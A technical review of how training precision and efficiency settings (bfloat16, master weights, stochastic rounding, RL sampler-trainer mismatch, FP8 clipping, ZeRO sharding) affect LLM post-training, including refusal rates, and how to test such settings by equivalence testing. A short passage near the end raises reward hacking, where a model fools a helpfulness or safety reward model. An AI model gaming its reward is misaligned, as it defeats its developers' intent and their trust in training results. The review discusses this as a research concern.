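The table shows how often the robot completed its task in simulation, averaged over two or three seeds with 500 attempts each.

| Model and learning rate | Without 32-bit copy | With 32-bit copy |
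|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| The same, planning more often | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| SmolVLA, 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In every comparison, every run with the copy beat every run without it. Singh had decided beforehand to call a difference large only if it reached 10 points, so the gains of 4.2 and 8.7 points do not count as large. The differences at the lower learning rates are much larger, but those models had not trained for long enough even with the copy.

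The loss gave little indication of how often the robot would fail. At SmolVLA's default learning rate, removing the copy lowered success by 10 points but raised the final loss only from 0.26 to about 0.29. At the lower rate, the robot almost always failed without the copy, even though the model's loss fell to 0.45.

An engineer may not know that the 32-bit copy of the weights is missing. Of the 12 robot-training codebases that Singh checked, 9 had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bfloat16 without this copy. Five of those 9 trained only small added adapters, whose learning rates are high enough that a typical update isn't lost to rounding. One library's instructions described the setting as mixed precision, although mixed precision normally includes a 32-bit copy.

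Dropping the copy acts somewhat like lowering the learning rate. Singh compared the two methods only at equal learning rates, so the results don't show whether a higher rate would make up for dropping the copy.

### The same comparison in DPO

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, tried many learning rates with and without master weights. The table gives the rates that produced the lowest final training loss for one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models when all transformer layers were trainable.

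| Training | With master weights | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0000054 | 0.000031 | 5.7 |
| DPO | 0.00000017 | 0.0000054 | 32 |

DPO did best at a much lower learning rate than SFT, and dropping the master weights raised DPO's best rate far more than SFT's. An engineer who tunes a DPO recipe with master weights and then drops them without retuning the learning rate would be training at about 1/32 of the best rate. At a learning rate of 0.00000017, a typical step can change only weights smaller than about 0.00006.

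The best learning rate also depended on how many layers were trainable. Doubling that number roughly halved the best rate with master weights, but lowered it by only about 30% without them. This weaker dependence remained when Chen and colleagues kept the gradients and Adam's averages in 32 bits, so rounding the weights was enough to cause it. That makes it somewhat more likely that lost weight updates, rather than the 16-bit averages, caused most of the damage in Singh's experiments.

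Lowering the learning rate slows training more without master weights, because it both shrinks the updates and causes more of them to be lost to rounding. In the range that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of weights that changed at each step was roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Progress per step is then roughly proportional to $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$, so halving the rate cuts progress to about a quarter.

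Learning-rate schedules should therefore also have a stronger effect. Under the linear schedule described in the section on curricula, the last third of the data gets 12% of the total learning rate. If progress depends on $\eta^2$, that third accounts for only about 5% of the total progress. Dropping the master weights could thus weaken the effect of whatever the model sees last, including safety examples, though nobody appears to have tested this.

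With a suitable learning rate, training without master weights can work well. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% after SFT, whether or not it was trained with master weights. Chen and colleagues also reached similar rewards in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. They conclude that dropping master weights is a safe way to save memory, but the coding test is too small to rule out a difference of several points, and similar scores don't mean that the models learned the same thing. At DPO's higher learning rate of 0.0000054, a typical step still changes only weights below about 0.002, so training relies on larger changes to fewer weights.

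### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to store the trainable weights in float32 and do the matrix multiplications in bfloat16. An engineer who adds these float32 master weights to a recipe tuned without them may need to lower the learning rate.

Stochastic rounding needs less memory. It rounds each weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. In the example above, a step of 0.0000005 has about a 1 in 244 chance of moving the weight up by the full gap of 0.00012, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On average, the weight moves by exactly the size of the step. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* found no statistically significant difference between bfloat16 weights with stochastic rounding and float32 weights in fine-tuning with the Adafactor optimizer. Another option is to store each weight's rounding error in a second 16-bit number and add it back at the next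 step.

Raising the learning rate needs no extra memory, but it can make the model drift further from its starting point. When Nazemi and colleagues doubled the rate to make up for slow learning in bfloat16, the model drifted about 1.5 times as far as a float16 model with the same reward. Stochastic rounding gave the same learning speed with little extra drift. They cite earlier work in which drift predicted how much a model forgot. That forgetting could include refusals, but they tested only mathematics.

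In reinforcement learning, the trainer also has to compute the loss on the same randomly rounded copy of the model that generates the answers. When Gao and Gao left out this step, training collapsed. When they included it, the model scored at least a point higher than with ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs and lower in one. The average gain was 6.1 points.

### Refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals. The DPO comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it reports training loss, not how the tuned models answer harmful requests. No published study appears to have run DPO or other safety training on the same model with and without master weights, or with ordinary and stochastic rounding, and then compared refusals.

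The direction of any effect probably depends on the purpose of the training. If DPO is meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the model should refuse less often when most of the updates are lost. If the training data are harmless and the model can already refuse, losing updates may protect that ability. In the Alpaca experiment described under packing, the lower learning rate led to about half as many harmful answers as the higher one.

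Until someone runs that comparison, an engineer can check whether a recipe loses updates with one line of code that prints the number format of the trainable weights when the optimizer starts, and a short test that counts how many stored weights change after a step. If the weights are in bfloat16 and almost none change, the trainer is discarding most of what the preference data should teach. If there is a 32-bit copy, a low count in the 16-bit weights is normal, and the safety tests should use the exact file the developer plans to release.

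## Float16, bfloat16 and the gap between training and sampling

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just written. Usually one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The answers therefore come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. DPO avoids this problem because its answers are already in the dataset.

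Researchers agree that the mismatch exists and is larger in bfloat16 than in float16, but they disagree about how often it ruins training and whether changing the number format is enough to prevent that.

### Why there are two programs

Generating answers is the slowest part of reinforcement learning. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took more than 70% of training time once answers could exceed 8,000 tokens. Engineers therefore sample with a program built for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron.

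The sampler generates one token at a time for many requests, while the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. The two programs split and order their sums differently, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in bfloat16. The sampler generated "The problem states that", but the trainer's most probable token after "states" was a colon with a line break. Most differences are much smaller. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference was small in every batch, but for some tokens one program's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's.

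Mixture-of-experts models have more of these extreme cases, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these routing disagreements were a major cause of the largest differences.

### How the mismatch biases an update

The trainer should follow the gradient

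$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{train}}}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the model as the trainer computes it. But the answers come from $\pi_{\text{sample}}$, the model as the sampler computes it. To remove the bias, the trainer can multiply each answer's contribution by the importance ratio

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

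Suppose the sampler refuses a request 50% of the time, but the trainer's probabilities imply 52%. Each refusal then needs a weight of 1.04 and each other answer a weight of 0.96.

Because the ratio is a product over tokens, small errors can compound. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower for every token, the ratio would be 0.90 after 100 tokens, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.0003 after 8,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured an average absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 per token in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in float16. The table shows the factor by which the ratio would typically be off (one standard deviation) if these errors were independent and normally distributed.

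| Length of answer | Bfloat16 | Float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| 8,000 tokens | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The true factors are probably larger because extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a mismatch of 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token for vLLM in bfloat16, in a related kind of training. If that is the average gap between the two log-probabilities, it adds up to 6.4 nats over 8,000 tokens, which is a probability ratio of about 1 to 600.

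GRPO already uses a ratio to limit how far training moves a token's probability. The ratio compares the token's current probability with its probability before the latest updates, and once it has moved too far, the trainer stops pushing the probability further in that direction. This is called clipping. If the trainer computes both probabilities, the ratio doesn't correct the mismatch, because it leaves out the probability the sampler computed.

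### The case for float16

Qi, Liu and colleagues argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (October 2025) that bfloat16 is the root cause of the mismatch. They recommended float16 for both the training and sampling programs, since its three extra mantissa bits make rounding errors eight times smaller. They found that the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities for whole answers was about 24 times smaller in float16.

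Their main experiment was a sanity test on problems the model should be able to learn. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, answer each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%, and they set the pass mark at about 95%. The table shows the main results. Paired figures come from two training libraries, VeRL and Oat.

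| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bfloat16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed early |
| GRPO, ratio capped for each token | bfloat16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, answers with a large ratio dropped | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with the full ratio | float16 | 99% | Stable and fast |

The algorithms performed almost identically in float16. On the 2024 AIME competition, which was not part of the training data, the float16 model scored 39% and the best bfloat16 model 34%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is one and a half problems.

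The results were similar in other settings. In bfloat16, training became unstable after about 150 steps for OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, and collapsed after about 600 steps for a Qwen model with a LoRA adapter. Both trained steadily in float16. Rewards also rose faster or higher in float16 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

Switching to float16 alone did not make the model better at answering. Before training, with an 8,000-token limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% on AIME 2024 in float16, 22.6% in bfloat16 and 22.3% in float32. Bfloat16 training was also stable when the sampler used float32, so computing gradients in bfloat16 does not by itself cause collapse. But sampling in float32 took nearly three times as long.

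### A smaller gap with a similar final reward

*Relax*, published in April 2026, reports a less dramatic result. Zhang, Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in float16 and in bfloat16. Float16 reduced the average difference in log-probability to about an eighth of its bfloat16 value, as in the figures above, and the model's reward became positive after about 15 steps instead of 30. But the final rewards differed by less than 0.03, and neither run collapsed. *Relax* does not state the dataset, the number of seeds or the length of the runs, so the result is weak evidence about long training.

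Software could explain part of the disagreement. Nazemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. In bfloat16, the model collapsed only when vLLM's TorchInductor optimizations, which compile it into faster code, were on. Turning them off slowed each training step by less than 2%. *Relax* samples with SGLang rather than vLLM, which may be why its bfloat16 run stayed stable. The optimizations may not explain every collapse, since Nazemi and colleagues tested vLLM versions 0.12 to 0.17, while the largest runs by Qi and colleagues used version 0.10.

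Nazemi and colleagues also made the two programs produce exactly the same probabilities, and the model still learned faster in float16. They attribute the remaining difference to weight updates lost to rounding, which the previous section describes. In their other runs, the bfloat16 models usually caught up on AIME. *Relax* shows the same pattern of faster early learning and similar final rewards. It attributes this pattern to the more accurate ratios, but lost updates could explain it at least as well.

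The length of training and the learning rate also affect the mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and saw accuracy collapse at around step 300 in bfloat16. A float16 run collapsed similarly, which contradicts the claim that changing the format is enough. The mismatch grew during training along with the noise in the gradient, but stayed small when the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001. They therefore attribute the mismatch partly to where training takes the weights.

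They also found an early warning well before the collapse, when the average answer tripled in length at around step 100. They derive an upper bound on the gradient's error that grows with the square of the answer's length, because each token adds error and also changes the text that later tokens depend on. Repeatedly halving the learning rate stabilized training in both formats. The halving started at about 1.8 times the step number at which answers suddenly grew longer.

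*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the best evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse rather than merely accompany one. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model's training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with VeXact. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO also stayed stable with VeXact on all three seeds. With vLLM, its reward fell to near zero or to about 0.4, depending on which program supplied the old probabilities for GRPO's ratio.

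In the run whose reward fell to near zero, the reward was already falling during the first 700 steps. The usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat during that time, so an engineer watching only those measures would have missed the problem.

These results suggest that bfloat16 widens the mismatch between training and sampling, which can destabilize training, but that the software, learning rate and answer length determine whether a run fails. Float16 lowers the risk of failure but doesn't eliminate it.

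Float16's narrow range is also a practical drawback, because small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, trainers multiply the loss by a large factor and then divide the gradients by the same factor. If a scaled gradient exceeds the largest float16 value, the trainer skips the update. Nazemi and colleagues saw this happen often when they trained a 397-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, even with a fairly small factor.

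### Other remedies

Multiplying by the exact importance ratio removes the bias in principle, but a few extreme ratios can dominate an update. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu, Zhao and colleagues studied, the theoretical bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as high with exact token-by-token correction as without any. Trainers therefore usually cap the ratio, often at 2 or 3, or drop tokens or answers whose ratio is too large, though both methods bring back some bias.

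Studies disagree on which version works best. Capping the ratio for each token failed in the sanity test by Qi and colleagues, but in *Beyond Precision* it was the only correction that prevented a collapse. In the VeXact experiments, capping token ratios and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch together gave results close to those without any mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose a cap that is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, since the same rounding error changes their ratios less. For each of the three models they trained, their method had the highest average score on five mathematics tests.

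Rejecting whole answers could also change what a model learns. If the trainer adds up the mismatch over all tokens, long answers are more likely to exceed the limit than short ones. In a mixed dataset, this could remove long solutions and keep short refusals, or remove refusals that follow a long chain of reasoning.

Correction also leaves what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap. Training optimizes the model under the trainer's arithmetic, but users get outputs computed by the sampler. Safety tests should therefore use the program and number format that will serve the released model.

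With a mixture-of-experts model, the sampler can record which experts it used for each token so that the trainer can use the same ones. In *Relax*, replaying the routing this way cut the mismatch between sampler and trainer by about 38% in one such model, but the reward curves were the same with and without it. Replay made training steps 1.9% slower in *Relax* and 32% slower in VeRL.

**Batch-invariant kernels.** A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. Batch-invariant kernels split each sum the same way regardless of batch size, so the other requests in a batch don't affect a token's probability. The sampler and trainer can still disagree if they use different kernels, so VeXact gives both the same kernels and model code. Fixing the split slows generation, and Nazemi and colleagues used this method only for their controlled comparisons.

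### Reinforcement learning in 8 bits

Engineers also use 8-bit numbers to speed up sampling, and some use them for training too. A common 8-bit format has only three mantissa bits, compared with bfloat16's seven, so the mismatch can be much larger. *FP8-RL* (2026) reports that 8-bit arithmetic made sampling 10% to 20% faster for ordinary models and 30% to 50% faster for mixture-of-experts models, but that matching bfloat16's accuracy still required ratio correction.

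Xi and colleagues sampled in 8 bits and trained in bfloat16. With answers of up to 4,000 tokens, the model did about as well as one that used bfloat16 for both. At 8,000 tokens it did worse, and at 16,000 its accuracy collapsed after 20 steps. Using the same 8-bit arithmetic for both sampling and training reduced the typical loss of accuracy from more than 5% to about 1%.

Using 8-bit precision throughout the pipeline can cause a different failure. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3-8B model trained this way produced more and more answers containing garbled text after about 100 steps. Only 6.64% of these answers had a positive advantage, so training should have made them rarer.

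The researchers traced the problem to GRPO's clipping. When an answer has a negative advantage, the trainer lowers the probability of each token until it reaches 80% of its old value, then stops. In 8 bits, both probabilities contain rounding errors, and dividing the new one by the old one made the relative error 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. The computed ratio therefore often fell below 0.8 when the true ratio had not, and the penalty disappeared too early. Late in training, nearly 90% of the tokens that lost their penalty this way came from the garbled answers.

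Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the garbled text from spreading, but also made penalties too strong and lowered the reward. The researchers then adjusted both clipping limits every 20 steps to match the effect of bfloat16. The table shows the average score on eight mathematics tests. The two 8-bit versions differ in how many numbers share a scaling factor.

| Training format | Usual limits | Adjusted limits |
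|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 57.6 | – |
| 8-bit, one factor per row | 47.0 | 56.5 |
| 8-bit, one factor per small block | 54.1 | 58.6 |

The same fault could weaken safety training, because reinforcement learning also uses negative advantages to discourage harmful answers. The effect may be smaller in safety training, since harmful answers are usually fluent and the lost penalties were mostly for garbled ones. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, but not harmful requests.

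### What the experiments measured

Nearly all of this evidence is rewards and test scores on mathematics. A few results describe other changes in behaviour, and they show that models with similar rewards can behave differently. When Nazemi and colleagues used stochastic rounding in a 30-billion-parameter model, its rewards closely matched those of the float16 model, but its answers were about 25% shorter. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The model's output became more varied during training with float16 and a separate fix for rounding, but less varied without them.

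None of these experiments measured refusals, honesty or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Math tasks reveal little about reward hacking because a program can check the final answer. A reward model that scores helpfulness or safety is easier to fool, and a format that speeds up learning might also help the language model find the reward model's flaws sooner.

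The mismatch might affect refusals less than mathematics, because errors have fewer tokens to build up over in a short refusal. But as noted earlier, responses are especially sensitive to rounding when the model is about as likely to refuse as to comply, and reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they refuse.

A comparison of refusals in the two formats would have to allow for the difference in learning speed, because the float16 model may be further along in training after the same number of steps. Comparing the models at the same reward as well as after the same number of steps would help separate the effect of the format from that of faster learning.

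## A faster training setting tested on refusals

Chang and colleagues, whose 150 models supplied most of the figures on run-to-run spread, also tested whether a faster training setting changed how often their models refused. They changed only how SFT divides its work and memory among several graphics processors (GPUs), which made that stage 3.12 times as fast. The data, their order and the loss stayed the same, so the two settings differed only in the order and grouping of bfloat16 gradient sums. Few published experiments isolate the effect of an efficiency setting on refusals this closely.

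### What sharding changes

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is to give each one a full copy of the model and different examples, then average their gradients before each optimizer step. This wastes memory because every GPU stores the same numbers. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) proposed dividing those numbers among the GPUs, which is called sharding. Mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer's data (the master weight and two running averages). ZeRO has three settings. The memory figures below are calculated from these sizes for a model with one billion weights on eight GPUs, and leave out the intermediate results of the computation.

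| Setting | What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| No sharding | Nothing | 16 GB |
| ZeRO-1 | Optimizer's data | 5.5 GB |
| ZeRO-2 | Optimizer's data and gradients | 3.75 GB |
| ZeRO-3 | Optimizer's data, gradients and weights | 2 GB |

ZeRO-3 saves the most memory, but the GPUs have to fetch weights from one another during every forward and backward pass. Chang and colleagues started with it because it was the SFT setting in the training code they used. When they profiled 50 steps, the GPUs spent only 17% of the time computing and 63% communicating without computing.

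Gradient accumulation adds to this overhead. Each update used 128 examples, which works out to eight micro-batches of two examples on each of eight GPUs. Under ZeRO-3, the GPUs combine their gradients after every micro-batch. According to the documentation for DeepSpeed, the library that runs ZeRO, each GPU under ZeRO-1 adds up the gradients of its own eight micro-batches, and the GPUs then combine the totals once, at the optimizer step.

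Both methods give the same total in exact arithmetic, but not in bfloat16. Suppose two GPUs process two micro-batches each. For one weight, the gradients are 1 and 0.003 on the first GPU, and 0 and 0.003 on the second, so the correct total is 1.006. Under ZeRO-1, the first GPU's sum of 1.003 rounds to 1, and the total is still rounded to 1 after the second GPU's 0.003 is added. Under ZeRO-3, the gradients from the two GPUs sum to 1 for the first micro-batch and 0.006 for the second, and the total rounds to 1.0078.

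Engineers often do these sums in 32 bits so that small numbers aren't lost when added to large ones, as *ZipCCL* (2026) notes. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) warns that rounding each machine's partial sum to bfloat16 can lose small contributions as the number of machines grows. The order of operations can also matter in practice. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) traces a gap between two versions of a backward pass to numerical differences, which disappeared when the researchers accumulated the gradients in 32 bits.

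Chang and colleagues read DeepSpeed's code before any training run to confirm that ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-3 both add gradients in bfloat16 and keep 32-bit master weights. They did not try training without DeepSpeed, because that would have accumulated gradients in 32 bits, changing the precision as well as the order of addition.

### Screening by a 50-step loss check

Before training whole models, Chang and colleagues ran several candidate settings for 50 SFT steps each. They compared the losses with those of two reference runs, which used the original ZeRO-3 settings and the same model and seed. They set the tolerance at 1.25 times the largest difference in loss between the two reference runs at any step. A candidate passed if its loss stayed within that tolerance of both reference runs at every step.

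| Candidate | Speed relative to original settings | Passed the loss check |
|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-3 with tuned communication settings | 1.40 | Yes |
| ZeRO-2 | 1.99 | No |
| ZeRO-1 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Two changed environment variables | 0.99 | Yes |

ZeRO-2 differed from a reference run by as much as 1.22, above the limit of 0.81. Chang and colleagues afterwards found that its loss was higher than that of the reference runs on 44 of 48 steps, by 0.37 on average. Random rounding would not usually push the loss in one direction so consistently, although successive steps are not independent. Chang and colleagues did not report a cause. Rajbhandari and colleagues had written that ZeRO does not affect how a model converges, so this result is a reason to test an implementation even when the method should be neutral in theory.

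They also did not train a complete model with ZeRO-2 in SFT, so nobody knows whether the higher loss would have changed refusals. All their models used ZeRO-2 for DPO, as in the published recipe. This does not bias the comparison of SFT settings, but it means the experiments can't show whether ZeRO-2 affects DPO.

The loss check takes little compute, since 50 steps are about 0.4% of the full SFT run, but it is imprecise. It depends on the largest difference at a single step, so a candidate whose loss was 0.3 too high at every step could pass. It can also reject a harmless setting. If a third run used the same settings as the two reference runs, each of the three pairs would be equally likely to have the largest difference. Two times out of three, the new run would therefore differ from one of the reference runs by more than they differ from each other. Multiplying the reference difference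 by 1.25 makes these false alarms rarer, but one pair of runs isn't enough to estimate how much rarer.

Another experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that the loss check did produce false alarms. To save GPU time, they tried running two training jobs at once on the same GPUs, which should leave each job's computation unchanged. Four of the six runs failed the check, including two with the same settings that had defined it. Their average losses differed from those of the reference runs by −0.02 to +0.11, much less than the 0.37 difference with ZeRO-2. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether sharing the GPUs affected training or the check was too strict.

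### Three criteria fixed in advance

ZeRO-1 was the fastest of the candidates that passed, so Chang and colleagues tested it on complete models. They had registered a rule that they would adopt it only if training was at least 1.3 times as fast and the resulting model met three criteria. They compared three models built from the same base model with the same post-training seed. One used ZeRO-3 for SFT, another repeated that run, and the third used ZeRO-1. All three then went through DPO under identical settings.

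The first criterion limited the distance between final weights. The two ZeRO-3 models were 6.40 units apart, and the ZeRO-1 model could be at most 1.25 times that distance from either of them. The second was whether the ZeRO-1 model's non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated with the first ZeRO-3 model's as well as the repeat run's did. The third compared refusal rates on the same seven public test sets used for the repeat DPO run.

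| Criterion | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance from first ZeRO-3 model | 1.25 times the repeat distance | 1.163 times |
| Weight distance from repeat run | 1.25 times the repeat distance | 1.249 times |
| Drop in corrected correlation | At most 0.01, or an interval that includes 0 | 0.0012 (−0.0037 to 0.0065) |
| Change in refusal rate | 3 points on each test set | Within 3 points on all seven |

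ZeRO-1 met every criterion, but the second weight distance was only just within the limit. If the two ZeRO-3 models had ended up 0.1% closer together, ZeRO-1 would have failed. The limit is based on one pair of runs, which is too few to make such a small margin meaningful. After SFT alone, where the rule did not apply, the ratio was 1.254.

The correlation criterion has a different weakness. A setting could pass just because its interval included 0, and a small, noisy test produces wide intervals that can easily include 0. That did not affect the outcome here, because the whole interval lay below 0.01 and would have passed a stricter rule requiring it to stay under the limit.

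On this evidence, Chang and colleagues adopted ZeRO-1 for SFT. SFT and DPO together became 2.22 times as fast, even though DPO ran at its old speed, and each model took 30 GPU-hours to train instead of 66. Over 150 models, that saves about 5,400 GPU-hours.

### Twelve models trained again

After the decision, Chang and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They had already trained 12 models under the old setting, using four post-training seeds for each of three base models. They trained all 12 again with ZeRO-1, which gave 12 pairs. The two models in each pair had the same base model and seed.

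The two models in a pair had an average corrected correlation of 0.9999 across the jailbreak prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.9988 to 1.0012. Models that differed in post-training seed correlated at about 0.984. In all 84 comparisons (12 pairs on seven test sets), the two models' refusal rates were within 3 points of each other, and the largest difference was 2.23 points.

The weights looked less reassuring, because the models in a pair were on average 1.40 times as far apart as the two ZeRO-3 models in the first test. Only 2 of the 12 pairs were within the limit of 1.25. The table shows the results for each base model, with averages calculated from the figures for each pair.

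| Base model | Average weight distance (repeat distance = 1) | Pairs within 1.25 | Average change in jailbreak non-refusals | Largest change in refusals on any test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 2 of 4 | +0.08 points | 1.09 points |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0 of 4 | +0.57 points | 2.23 points |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0 of 4 | +0.14 points | 1.25 points |

Chang and colleagues did not count the 10 larger distances as failures because they had set the limit using base model 1 alone. That is reasonable, since repeat runs of the other two base models may also end up further apart, but the team made no repeat runs of those models under the old setting to check this. Weight distance was also a poor guide to behaviour. Base model 3 had the largest weight distances, yet its refusal rates changed less than base model 2's.

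The models trained with ZeRO-1 refused slightly less often on every test set, by 0.11 to 0.41 points on average. Results on the seven test sets tend to move together, so their agreement adds little evidence. On the jailbreak prompts, non-refusals rose in 9 of the 12 pairs, and the average change across all 12 was an increase of 0.26 points. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.1 to 0.6 points. If the effect varies between base models, there are only three independent results, and the interval widens to about −0.4 to 0.9. Both intervals include zero, and even the upper end of the wider one is less than half the 2.1-point standard deviation between post-training seeds.

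### How far the result can be trusted

The 12 pairs are much stronger evidence than the test that led to adoption. They cover three base models and four data orders, and the two models in each pair share a seed, which removes most of the noise. The change in non-refusals had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across the pairs, compared with about 3 points for the difference between two models with different seeds. The 12 pairs were therefore enough to rule out an average effect of several points, while comparing 12 unmatched models on each side would have given a far less precise estimate.

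The judge's errors make the measured differences somewhat uncertain. Hand labels suggest that WildGuard classified about 37% of real refusals on jailbreak prompts as non-refusals. If that share was the same under both settings, a measured difference of 3 points would correspond to a real difference of about 5. The correction described earlier instead assumes that the judge's precision is constant, which would make the real difference smaller than the measured one. Under either assumption, an average shift of 0.26 points remains small.

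The models in all 12 pairs have one billion parameters and come from three pretraining runs on the same text, followed by one post-training recipe. Larger models train on more GPUs, so their gradient sums have more parts and are rounded in more places. They also often need ZeRO-3 to fit in memory. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that, in this recipe, regrouping the gradient sums in SFT did not meaningfully change refusals compared with the effect of the choice of seed.

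### What carries over to other tricks

The result is most relevant to tricks that change only the order in which numbers are added, such as gradient accumulation with a correct loss denominator and packing that meets the conditions described earlier. Even these change somewhat more than the switch to ZeRO-1, which did not affect the forward pass, because they can also alter the rounding inside each layer.

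An engineer has to confirm that an efficiency setting has no other effect on training. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* (2026) corrected a fault that appeared when users combined ZeRO-1 with 32-bit gradient accumulation. Each GPU added the gradient from its last micro-batch after the GPUs had averaged the gradients from the earlier ones. Each GPU updates only its own share of the weights, so most weights never received most of those last gradients. With eight GPUs and eight micro-batches, about 11% of the intended gradient would have been missing.

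In a test with a small model, two DeepSpeed runs that should have matched finished with losses 0.103 apart, compared with 0.0002 without DeepSpeed. The fault did not affect accumulation in bfloat16, which Chang and colleagues used. But an engineer who cited their result and then switched to 32-bit accumulation for extra safety could have triggered it.

The result provides little evidence about length-sorted batching, or about packing that puts more examples into each update, because both change which examples the model learns from at each step. It also does not cover training without master weights, since both settings kept them. Length sorting changes the data order even when the seed is the same, so pairing runs by seed is less useful and a test of the same precision needs many more runs.

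## How to test a trick for effects on safety-relevant behaviour

A useful test of an efficiency trick can show either that the trick changes a behaviour or that any change is too small to matter. Most published comparisons can show only that a behaviour changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, which resemble the claims engineers make about training tricks. None of the 16 sources had stated in advance how large a difference would count as a loss, and ten made the claim using only words such as "negligible", with no number.

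### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the trick had no effect. A non-significant result may mean that the trick is harmless or that the test was too small to detect an effect.

Suppose a trick raises a model's non-refusal rate by 4 points, and the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs of the same recipe. If an engineer trains three models with the trick and three without, a t-test at the 5% level would miss the effect about three times out of four. With fewer runs it would miss the effect even more often, so if "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a weaker test makes passing easier.

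Large tests have the opposite problem of detecting differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found a statistically significant difference between the languages for 4 of 12 models. Those differences were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses the prompts where two models' results differ and can detect small losses of accuracy. But it only tests whether those two particular models differ. With thousands of prompts, it would often find a difference even between two models trained without the trick that differ only in their random seeds.

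### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the trick does have an effect large enough to matter, and asks whether the data rule that out. The method comes from drug research, where companies need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. Applied to a training trick, it works as follows:

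1. Before training, choose an equivalence margin $\delta$.
2. Train several models with the trick and several without. Calculate the difference $D$ between the two groups' average behaviour, and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of $-\delta$ or lower.
4. Test whether they rule out a true difference of $+\delta$ or higher.
5. Call the trick neutral on that behaviour only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

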